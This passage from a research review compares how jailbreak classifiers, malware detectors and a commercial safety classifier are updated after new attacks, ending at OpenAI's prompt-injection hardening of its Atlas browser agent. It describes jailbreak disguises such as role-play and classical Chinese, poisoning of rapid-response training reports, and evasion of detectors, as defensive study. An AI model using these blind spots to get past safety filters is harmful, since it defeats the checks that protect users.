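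Retraining a classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Any retraining of the classifiers during those months, however fast, had no effect on that traffic.

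*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier research version of the classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. The paper presents a successor that is more robust, much cheaper to run and less likely to block harmless requests. For a large service, these savings may matter more than the cost of retraining, because every request has to pass through the classifier.

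### Storing attacks instead of retraining

Instead of retraining, several later designs store past attacks and look them up whenever a request arrives. New entries take effect at once, so recovery can be very fast once somebody has identified the attack. *RapidResponseBench* already included a simple version, which gave retrieved examples to Llama Guard 2.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) gives the examples to the main model instead. The defender stores safe responses to known attacks, and the system adds the most relevant ones to the model's context before the model answers. The design depends on a few examples being enough to stop a new attack, and on the search finding the right type among many others. If an attack resembles nothing in the store, the search finds no useful examples.

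*Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) stores the main model's internal activity instead of the text. The system compares the activity each new request causes with stored records of attacks and harmless requests, and makes a first guess from the closest matches. One AI agent then drafts a response, and another checks whether answering or refusing was correct. The result enters the memory only after this check, which addresses the main weakness of a classifier that learns from its own verdicts. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers who rent a model through an interface couldn't use it. The paper reports 98% accuracy in its abstract but an average of 85% in its introduction, which makes the method's performance hard to judge.

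Another design stores both attacks and written descriptions of how they work. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) first compares each request with known jailbreaks, then with summaries of attack strategies drawn from new research papers. A second check examines the main model's answer. If that check catches an attack that the first one missed, the system adds the attack to its store. When the system started with an empty store and learned only from these catches, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

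The system detected close to 100% of attacks built on a fixed template, often after only a few examples. When another model reworded the attack each time, it caught only 70% to 91%, even with its stores full. Retraining on variants may work better against these reworded attacks, since it exposes a classifier to many wordings of one strategy.

The feedback loop also learns only from attacks that the second check catches after the first misses them. Chang and colleagues examined jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from one unprotected model. The full system's first check missed 13.7% of them, and the second caught only 15.9% of those. The system could therefore learn from about one in six of the attacks that passed the first check, and it would keep missing the rest unless they turned up in an outside source.

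Each harmless request must pass both checks, which together take about ten seconds and cost roughly 0.9 cents, or about $9,000 a day for a service with a million harmless requests daily. The false-positive rate was 1.6%, against 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's classifier that detected far fewer attacks. At the same service, that would mean 16,000 wrongly blocked requests a day instead of 1,000. The expense, delays and wrongful blocks continue after every repair, whereas the main cost of retraining ends when the new classifier is released. A store of attacks may therefore also work best as a stopgap.

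### Checking the examples

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers could corrupt the examples from which a rapid response system learns.

In one of the two checks tested, a separate model screened each reported jailbreak before the generating model saw it. The screen wrongly rejected 3.8% of 300 genuine reports. It missed 10.3% of corrupted reports overall and 24.1% of the type that was hardest to detect. Genuine reports are themselves attacks, so they are difficult to tell apart from corrupted ones. Wrongly rejecting a report does little harm if similar ones follow, but if it is the only example of a new jailbreak, rejecting it delays the repair. Cleaning suspicious reports so that the company could still use them worked badly. It left 35% of correctly flagged reports empty and 56% with traces of the corruption.

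The other protection was to generate variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. This removed the effect completely in the one case Huang and colleagues tried. They caution that their attacks were fixed and written by hand, and that other researchers have broken the same kinds of protection with adaptive attacks. They also suggest that a specialised paraphrasing model might be harder to manipulate but would probably write worse variants. Worse variants would weaken the repair, since the fine-tuned classifier in RapidResponseBench improved when a better model generated them.

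Defenders can also check for damage after training by testing the classifier on new harmless requests. They should report results separately for each subject, because an average can hide a problem in one of them. Anthropic's biology result shows that such problems can arise even without an attacker.

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation, strong generalisation and resistance to manipulated training data. Their experiments show that these goals conflict, but not that the conflict is unavoidable. Sangfor's human check takes about two hours, including preparing the evidence, which would add little to the recovery time of a company that needs days to release a new classifier.

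## Malware detectors retrained month after month

Sangfor's staff can check each new jailbreak technique by hand because so few arrive, but antivirus companies receive far more material. McAfee was already receiving over 300,000 files a day in 2014, according to *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015). The paper presents a detector that relies on human experts for about 80 files a day and classifies the rest itself, using features such as the system functions a program calls, the files it changes and the network addresses it contacts.

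These features go out of date. Malware authors add functions and disguise their code, while the makers of ordinary software release new versions. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between old training data and new programs concept drift. Some of this drift is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit drafts to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file, and rework them until no product flags them.

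### Why tests must follow the order of time

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed malware and false alarms, dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Many earlier papers missed this decline because they split their data into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of near copies, so a random split puts relatives of most test programs into the training set, including some that appeared after the test program did. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. With random splits, two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

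Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require every training app to be older than every test app. Malicious and harmless apps must also come from the same months, since a detector may otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. Finally, the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps has an F1 score of 0.71 if 10% of the test apps are malicious, but 0.89 if 90% are.

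To compare detectors over a long period, they use the area under the curve of monthly scores:

$$\text{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 s_1+s_2+\dots+s_{N-1}+\tfrac12 s_N}{N-1}$$

Here s₁ is the score, such as F1, in the first month, s₂ is the score in the second, and so on, and N is the number of months. The result is close to a plain average of the monthly scores, and a perfect detector would get 1.

Newer datasets make such tests possible on recent software. *LAMDA* (2025) has over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and covers 1,380 malware families. About 37% of the apps are malicious, so a tester who wanted a realistic 10% would have to leave out roughly four-fifths of the malware. *EMBER2024* (2025) has 3.2 million files in six formats. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with EMBER2024 catches 94.48% of malware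 at a 1% false-positive rate, but does much worse on a set of 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first.

### Sending the most doubtful apps to analysts

Chen and colleagues update their detector every month. The first part of its network, the encoder, turns each app into a list of numbers that serves as its position in space. Training pulls members of the same malware family as close together as possible. It also penalises the network when two malicious apps, or two harmless ones, are more than a distance m apart, and when a malicious app and a harmless one are less than 2m apart. A new malware family should then land nearer to other malware than to harmless apps. The second part of the network classifies each app as malicious or harmless.

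The system scores each new app to choose which ones analysts will check. It provisionally treats its own verdict on the app as correct, calculates how badly the app then fits among its nearest neighbours in the training set, and adds a term for how uncertain the verdict is. An app judged harmless gets a high score if it lies between harmless and malicious neighbours. Each month, analysts receive the highest-scoring apps, up to a fixed number, and decide whether each is malicious and which malware family it belongs to.

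The system adds these apps to the training set and continues training from its existing weights, which worked better than training from scratch. New apps make up a tiny part of the training set, but the existing network makes its largest errors on them, so further training concentrates on them. All the old apps stay in the set as well. This full replay guards against the forgetting seen in image classifiers, though a company that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day could not keep them all indefinitely.

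The table compares this method with the earlier method that did best in most of the tests, a simple linear classifier that sends analysts the apps it classifies with the least confidence. Each cell gives the false-negative rate (the share of malware missed) and then the false-positive rate, both in per cent.

| Labels per month | 2013–2018, earlier method | 2013–2018, new method | 2020–2021, earlier method | 2020–2021, new method |
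|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.92 / 0.61 | 15.15 / 0.52 | 48.77 / 0.29 | 27.65 / 0.53 |
| 100 | 15.41 / 0.68 | 13.69 / 0.44 | 43.07 / 0.32 | 27.35 / 0.41 |
| 200 | 14.07 / 0.86 | 9.42 / 0.48 | 40.31 / 0.37 | 27.67 / 0.39 |
| 400 | 12.86 / 0.90 | 7.84 / 0.50 | 34.73 / 0.43 | 21.49 / 0.31 |

Over the earlier period, a detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. The new method, given labels for 200 apps a month (about 4% of those that arrived), missed 9.42%. It raised 480 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless apps, compared with 860 for the earlier method.

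The detector did worse on the newer apps, missing more than a fifth of the malware even with 400 labels a month. Going from 50 labels to 200 made no difference. The encoder also seems to matter more on these apps than the new way of choosing which ones to label. When Chen and colleagues combined the encoder with an older selection method, it missed 28.54% of malware at 200 labels a month, barely more than the full system.

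The choice of which apps to send to analysts can still decide whether a detector recovers at all. In June 2014 a ransomware family called Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the detectors missed, and both the new and the earlier method missed every Mecor sample. The new method's F1 score fell to 0.83. It sent some Mecor apps to the analysts that month, and by July its score was back to 0.94. The earlier method never sent them a Mecor app, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

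### The wait for correct labels

The one-month recovery from Mecor assumes that correct labels are available immediately. Chen and colleagues had no real analysts, so they used VirusTotal's verdicts from years later. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that, in practice, correct labels can take from ten days to more than two years to appear.

Miller and colleagues measured how much late labels reduce detection, using 1.1 million files submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. They retrained a detector every week and treated scans made at least eight months after a file first appeared as the correct labels. With only the labels available at the time, the detector caught 76% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. It caught 80% when correct labels arrived four weeks after each file, and 84% when they arrived after one week. With correct labels from the start, as most research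 assumes, it caught 92%.

Nearly all late corrections change a file's label from harmless to malicious. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. Fresh training data therefore contains malware labelled harmless, and a detector trained on it learns to let similar files through.

Deployed products have the same delay. A report by the security company Damballa, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. Most of that delay comes before the defender knows that a file is malicious, so it lengthens the exposure window but not the recovery time.

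One response is to wait for better labels. *SEED* (2026) tests delays of one, three and eleven months before new samples enter the store used for replay. Waiting keeps wrong labels out of the store, but it leaves the detector without the new samples until then.

The detector can also label files itself. *ADAPT* (2025) retrains a detector on its own predictions so that it can adapt before the correct labels arrive. This approach worked for the jailbreak classifier of Piet and colleagues, but it has failed in malware detection. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Android system that quickly corrupted itself by training on its own mistakes. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, reduce this risk by retraining on analysts' labels first. The updated detector then labels the files it is most confident about. It can use a lower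 confidence threshold for malware than for harmless files, which would otherwise dominate the new training data. The combination needed up to 90% fewer manual labels than labelling every file, with comparable detection on Android and Windows.

### How many labels are enough

The first few labels help most. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained DREBIN and MaMaDroid every month on different shares of the new apps, choosing those the detectors classified with the least confidence. The last two columns give the area-under-time score for F1.

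| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled over two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling them all, and labelling 25% gave the full benefit. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an average company can label about 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling every app would take 900 days, longer than the two years in which the apps appeared, while labelling 1% would take nine days.

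Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern on Windows files. Without reviewers, their detector caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false-positive rate. Ten reviews a day raised detection to 77% and 80 a day raised it to 89%, but more reviews added little beyond that. The system labelled a file malicious if antivirus products had flagged it or if its own model scored it very highly. It sent reviewers the most suspicious of the remaining files, where a review was most likely to change the label. Reviewers who missed 10% of malware and mislabelled 5% of harmless files still raised detection to 82%.

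Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this selection method by submitting apps designed to look doubtful, so that analysts label them. Even correct labels on such apps could gradually shift the detector's decision boundary and let other malware through.

### How often to retrain

*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) used 3.7 million Windows files that the antivirus company Avast collected in the second half of 2019. Models trained on files from July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of the malware in some October weeks, while models trained on September's files caught over 95%. At the study's sampling rate of about 10,000 malicious files a day, the older models would miss 2,500 to 4,000 a day and the newer ones fewer than 500. The decline was not steady, though, since even old models caught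 more than 80% in one week at the end of November.

Retraining more often brings diminishing gains. Miller and colleagues found that they began to level off at an interval of about two weeks. If new malware appears at random times, the next update comes half an interval later on average, which is about 15 days with monthly retraining, seven with fortnightly and three and a half with weekly. This may explain the levelling off, since going from fortnightly to weekly saves only three and a half days, which matters little if the correct labels take a month to arrive.

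Computing time is rarely the obstacle to retraining. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* by Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), a monthly update of a Windows detector took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. Such a detector needs updates because the malware it faces keeps changing. In the paper's 2024 data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

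A company can also wait to retrain until it notices that performance has dropped. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule is simple and predictable but wastes effort in quiet periods and, if the interval is long, misses malware that spreads only briefly. Waiting for a drop avoids the wasted effort, but if the company needs correct labels to detect the drop, late labels will delay retraining. Neither policy guarantees steady protection. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, found that even retrained detectors may perform unevenly over time.

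### Deliberate evasion and later malware

Malware authors alter their programs to get past detectors. Bošanský and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps detectors catch the next month's malware and found almost no benefit. On a public dataset, one form of adversarial training improved detection by 1.2 points in two of the months, but at looser thresholds it reduced detection by about 0.6 points on average. On Avast's data, another form was up to three points worse than ordinary training. The altered samples used in training fooled the current detector, but real malware authors changed their programs in other ways.

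False alarms stayed close to the intended rate because the researchers set each model's threshold to produce that rate. In one exceptional week, a model with a 10% target wrongly flagged 22% of harmless files. Predicting how each malware family would change, based on how families had changed before, worked better than adversarial training. It raised detection by up to 10%, though in a test limited to families that change a lot.

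*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) followed seven Android malware detectors for three years. Adversarial training lowered their average F1 score in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over the whole period it raised the average slightly, but far less than monthly updates with 400 labels did.

| Treatment | F1 over three years (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
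| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9 |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates that include attacked samples | 49.0 | 0.6 |

Ordinary updates kept the detectors current but gradually reduced their resistance to evasion, much as fine-tuning on a new attack did in image classifiers. Replay again prevented most of the loss, and it lowered F1 by less than one point compared with monthly updates alone. However, the attackers in this test kept using the methods they had learned at the start. An attacker who trained against each updated detector, as KataGo's opponents did, would probably succeed more often.

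Protection against one kind of evasion may do nothing against another. Li and colleagues tried two attacks on their monthly updated detector. One altered the numbers that the detector computes from a file, and succeeded 100% of the time. The other altered the file itself while keeping the program working, and succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training on altered files cut the success rate of the file attack to 5.1%, but the attack on the computed numbers still always succeeded. Training against altered numbers gave no consistent protection against altered files.

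Li and colleagues also held the false-positive rate fixed, so any loss of accuracy showed up as missed malware. Training on altered versions of the newest files lowered detection of ordinary malware by at most four points, and each monthly update took 0.76 hours. Altering the older training files as well cut the attack's success only slightly further, to 3.2%, but it lowered detection by 32 to 44 points and each update took 18.4 hours.

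## A commercial safety classifier updated within a day

Anti-malware companies may wait weeks for reliable labels before they can retrain. Sangfor shortens that wait for its safety classifier by having language models write labelled examples as soon as staff confirm a new attack. Ming and colleagues call the system Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG) and describe how it operated between April and June 2026 in a product customers were already using. The classifier Sangfor deployed on 30 March was trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records.

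They follow six updates in detail. Three dealt with new disguises for familiar harmful requests: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three dealt with harmful content that the classifier's training had not covered: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The gambling update is the main example below.

### How a failure comes to light

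Staff can look for new disguises in forums and research papers, but new kinds of harmful content are harder to spot because the wording looks ordinary. For example, someone who wants help with gambling may ask which betting system is more scientific. According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor learns about most of the kinds its classifier misses from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through.

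Sangfor also searches live traffic for harms that nobody has named yet. A separate model converts each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its meaning, and the system then calculates a novelty score:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \mathrm{NN}_{10}(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

NN₁₀(x) means the ten training examples closest in meaning to x. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so a high score means that even the closest training examples are about something else. The system sets aside conversations that score above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, it scores each training example against the rest and picks the value that only 1% of them exceed. It recalculates the cutoff after every update, so that a category no longer looks new once the classifier has learned it.

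About 1% of familiar traffic would presumably exceed this cutoff too, or 10,000 conversations a day for a service that handles a million. The system therefore groups similar conversations and sends staff only groups of at least 30. Staff decide whether a group represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. The minimum group size reduces their workload but lengthens the exposure window, because a new harm has to appear about 30 times before the system sends it to staff. A rare but serious harm might never appear that often. Ming and colleagues do not say how many threats the novelty score flagged before a customer or staff member noticed them, so its value for early discovery is unproven.

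Once staff have confirmed a problem, they write a description of it, including what does and doesn't count as harmful, and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, a request is harmful if it helps or encourages somebody to gamble, but not merely because it mentions betting.

### Writing and selecting the training examples

Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1) imitate the confirmed gambling examples to produce about 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless records in each of the two languages. For a new disguise, the system instead applies the disguise to plain requests from a store of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless ones. Peng and colleagues similarly kept a jailbreak's disguise and changed the request inside it.

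All the harmless records in the gambling update are near misses, which are legitimate requests that share the subject and vocabulary of the harmful ones, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. If the harmless records had been recipes and travel questions, the word "baccarat" would have appeared only in harmful ones. The classifier could then have done well in training by learning to block every request that contained the word, including those from people trying to prevent gambling. When the word appears in both harmful and harmless records, it no longer predicts the label, so the classifier has to learn what the request is for. In updates for new disguises, most of the harmless records are ordinary requests in the same disguise, and 20% to 30% are near misses.

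Other developers have adopted the same idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier trained on a harmless counterpart for each of its harmful subcategories. Ming and colleagues did not train a version without near misses, so their results cannot isolate the effect. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) provides better evidence. In it, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. When they added closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but refusals of harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

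An automated check then tests whether each record has the right format and label, using rules based on the staff's description. A general question such as "is this harmful?" works badly because a betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their words. Records that fail go back for rewriting.

Next, the deployed classifier judges each remaining record eight times, with some randomness. A record counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if the classifier's average confidence is 80% or lower. The system keeps every hard record. It also keeps one easy record for every four hard ones in the category, harmful or harmless, that the classifier handles worse, and one for every two in the other category. The totals for the gambling update imply about 1,520 hard harmful records and 560 hard harmless ones. The system would then have added about 380 easy harmful records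 and 280 easy harmless ones, which gives the reported total of 2,740 out of 4,000.

The easy records are necessary. A classifier trained only on the hard gambling records reached an F1 score of 90.06, compared with 98.61 for the chosen mix of easy and hard records. But training on all 4,000 records gave 97.32, and for role-play the full set and the selection scored nearly the same (98.46 and 98.44). The main benefit of selection is therefore a smaller training set. For role-play with hard records only, Ming and colleagues list an F1 of 89.37, but the detection and false-positive rates beside it imply about 93.6. Leaving out the easy records therefore probably lowered the role-play score less than they report.

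### Retraining and the release rule

Each update starts again from Qwen3-1.7B, the general-purpose language model on which Sangfor built the classifier, and trains on the data kept from every round. (An equation in the paper's overview shows training continuing from the deployed classifier, but the detailed description says it starts from the base model.) Keeping all the old data is a form of replay, and starting afresh means that damage from a failed update doesn't carry over to later versions. In the image experiments, training from scratch took much longer than fine-tuning. It is practical for Sangfor because its model is small and trains in about six hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

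Training will take longer, however, as the dataset grows. Each round adds 2,000 to 2,800 records. At 15 threats every two months, the original 200,000 records would double in roughly 10 to 13 months. Training would then take about 12 hours if the time grows in proportion to the data.

After training, the release rule also determines what happens if the new version falls short:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest fall on an earlier threat | Next step |
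|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | Generate new examples |
| 90 to 95 | Any | Corrective training |
| 95 or more | More than 5 points | Corrective training |
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | Release |

In corrective training, the model makes several attempts at each record and is rewarded for correct answers, with a heavier penalty for missing harm than for a false alarm. If the model keeps failing on a threat, staff take over. Two of the six updates needed this corrective stage. It raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 for classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 for role-play. During the role-play update, it also improved the scores on all four earlier threats, but the score on mathematical disguises, which the classifier had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. The rule does not account for such losses because it covers only known threats.

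The threshold of 95 also allows many false positives if the detection rate is high enough. Sangfor's role-play test has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless requests. A classifier that caught every harmful request could wrongly flag 132 of the harmless ones, about a fifth, and still pass. The actual updates did far better, but a separate limit on false positives would be safer. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so a score could fall by four points in each of several successive updates without blocking a release.

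### What the 16 hours include

An ordinary update takes about 16 hours (two of staff work, five of generation, three of checking and six of training), and corrective training brings the total to 24 hours. Staff took 40 to 90 hours when they did the whole job by hand, labelling examples and retraining until the result was good enough.

Ming and colleagues say that the system reaches the same or a better F1 in "roughly a fifth of the time". The table shows the system's time as a share of the manual time.

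| | Against 40 hours by hand | Against 90 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update (16 hours) | 40% | 18% |
| With corrective training (24 hours) | 60% | 27% |

"A fifth" therefore holds only when comparing an ordinary update with the slowest manual repairs. The six updates averaged just under 19 hours, which is 29% of the midpoint of the manual range. If an update failed and the system had to generate, check and train again, the update would take about 30 hours. The system probably reduces staff time more than elapsed time, because each threat requires only about two hours of human work.

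The 16 to 24 hours exclude the time before a customer complains or 30 similar conversations accumulate, as well as the release review that follows. Full recovery therefore takes longer, by an unknown amount.

Ming and colleagues say that discovery and release review now limit how fast threats are handled, and their other figures are consistent with this. Fifteen threats at 16 to 24 hours each would occupy the system for 240 to 360 hours, at most a quarter of two months. Staff used to handle three or four threats a month, and that number has only about doubled, even though each repair now takes a fifth to three-fifths as long as before.

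Reviewing a classifier update before release can take a lot of work. According to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), staff at Uber usually update a safety classifier by editing its written lists of allowed and forbidden requests instead of retraining it. Each new version must pass tests on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic, and then a person must approve it. It first runs in shadow mode, judging live requests without affecting users, and then goes through a limited rollout. If something goes wrong, Uber keeps or restores the old version.

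Shadow mode can expose mistakes that a test set would miss, but only if people check which verdicts were right. Pal and colleagues warn against treating a change in the share of blocked requests, or the share of requests on which the old and new versions disagree, as an error rate.

### Results over six rounds

The table shows F1 on the test set for each threat, in the order in which Sangfor dealt with them.

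| Threat | First version | Just before its update | Just after its update | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Gambling help | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical notation | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

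Once Sangfor had trained its classifier against a threat, the classifier's score on that threat never fell more than 1.5 points below its level right after that update. Replay prevented nearly all forgetting, as it did for KataGo.

The role-play update mainly reduced false positives. The first version caught 97.38% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones (430 of 643). After the update, the classifier blocked 1.71% of the harmless requests (11) and caught 97.70% of the harmful ones. The gambling update raised detection from 42.58% of harmful requests (152 of 357) to 98.88% (353) and cut the false-positive rate from 17.79% to 1.50%. Both comparisons start from the first version, so they include small gains from the updates in between.

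The starting rates overstate how often the classifier erred in everyday use, because Sangfor built the test sets mainly from requests that the classifier had got wrong. The first version may therefore have blocked less than two-thirds of all harmless role-play by Sangfor's customers. Ming and colleagues say the classifier had let the harmful cases through, but that cannot be true of all of them if the first version caught nearly all the harmful role-play.

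Ming and colleagues also tracked the classifier's scores on six public benchmarks of general safety screening. Five scores ended between 0.08 and 3.01 points higher than they started. The sixth, on a moderation benchmark from OpenAI, started at 77.00, fell from 77.75 to 73.76 with the gambling update, recovered to 76.95 with the next update and finished at 76.76. The release rule does not cover these benchmarks, so even a much larger fall would not have stopped the gambling update.

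Results on published attacks were weaker. The researchers assembled three test sets from published methods, one for each kind of disguise, and did not use them for training. The final version had F1 scores of 94.03 on classical Chinese, 97.08 on role-play and 92.36 on mathematical notation. These sets contain no harmless requests, so false alarms cannot lower F1, and the scores correspond to detection rates of about 89%, 94% and 86%. Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a public classifier about a third of the size, scored slightly higher on the published role-play attacks (97.78) without any of Sangfor's updates.

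The method does not seem to depend on a particular base model. Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds on three other models, with two to eight billion parameters, and the final F1 scores on Sangfor's six threats were all above 95.

### AdaptiveGuard and harm that looks ordinary

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the discovery of attacks as well as the repair. Their small classifier (137 million parameters) measures how far each prompt lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. If the distance to the nearer average is greater than for 99% of training prompts, the system flags the prompt as unfamiliar and updates a small set of added weights.

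In tests with ten known disguises, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of attacks. It typically reached its best defence against a new disguise after two updates of 0.6 seconds each, and its F1 on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. These update times are not comparable with Sangfor's 16 hours because they cover only training and because Yang and colleagues tested adaptation only on attacks the detector had already flagged.

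They also describe no step in which anyone confirms that a flagged prompt is an attack. Judging by their figures, the detector flagged about 3.5% of plain-language prompts, which would be 35,000 a day for a service that receives a million such prompts daily. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, so many disguised prompts may have stood out by their length alone.

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice, which look like ordinary statements, so it never updated on them and its F1 scores stayed at 18.80 and 70.05. It did flag gambling requests, so it can detect some new content. On the four threats it detected, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, but the researchers still let it train on all the data that Sangfor's system had generated. Its F1 scores on those four threats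 were between 86.35 and 94.49, compared with 96.24 to 98.20 for Sangfor's final version.

The comparison shows that a detector for unusual prompts cannot be the only trigger for updates. Sangfor's staff confirmed every threat, while AdaptiveGuard had to find each one on its own, so the comparison doesn't show that Sangfor has automated discovery any better. Piet and colleagues' monitor would probably miss the same content, because it examines a request only if a moderation tool flags the answer as harmful, and the tool is unlikely to flag a calm false statement about who governs a city.

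### What Sangfor's own tests leave unknown

SESG closed 14 of the 15 threats that arose between April and June without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed twice to close it because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, and staff then took over. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, which make up nearly all of Sangfor's traffic. It does not cover attacks that steer a chatbot gradually over many turns.

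The final version scored higher than eight public classifiers on all six of Sangfor's own test sets, but only Sangfor's classifier had been trained against those threats. The other developers may also have had different policies. Sangfor's harm categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction it serves, and another company's classifier might allow a false territorial claim because that company's policy doesn't prohibit such claims.

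Results on test prompts from one source can also be a poor guide to performance on others. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public classifiers on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, one of the classifiers in Sangfor's comparison, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. The new set is small and uses different disguises, so unfamiliar wording may not explain the whole fall, but results on the published prompts had clearly overstated how well the classifiers worked.

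Sangfor set aside the 30 or more examples behind each update before building the test sets, so none of those examples appear in the tests. The examples and test requests still come from the same traffic, and some test requests may be close variants of the examples that guided training. Uber avoids this problem by keeping all variants of an attack campaign on the same side of the training-test split. Some of Sangfor's test sets are small. The one for dangerous safety advice has only 56 harmless requests, so a single mistake changes its false-positive rate by 1.8 percentage points.

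Unlike KataGo's opponents, nobody in these tests studied an updated version to find a new way past it. Sangfor has published its test sets, so outsiders can repeat the measurements, but they would need new attacks on the current version to find out how long a repair lasts.

Ming and colleagues also give no false-positive rate for Sangfor's everyday traffic, before or after any update. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests in production. Without a similar figure, Sangfor's customers cannot tell how many legitimate users they have lost or regained because of the updates.

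## AI agents trained on prompt injections that the developer finds first

Sangfor starts work on a new attack once a customer complains or about 30 similar conversations have accumulated. A developer can start earlier by attacking its own product. If the developer fixes a weakness before any outsider finds it, the weakness does no harm, even if the fix takes a long time.

Suppose a repair takes 14 days. The developer finds a weakness on 1 March and releases the repair on 15 March, so an outsider who finds the same weakness on 10 March can use it for five days. If the developer had waited for reports and first heard of the attack on 13 March, the outsider would have had 17 days. The recovery time is 14 days in both cases, so it doesn't show the benefit of searching.

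### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often in the user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI launched it in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that month that users were already sharing successful prompt injections against it. In December the company released a security update in response to a class of attacks it had found itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process.

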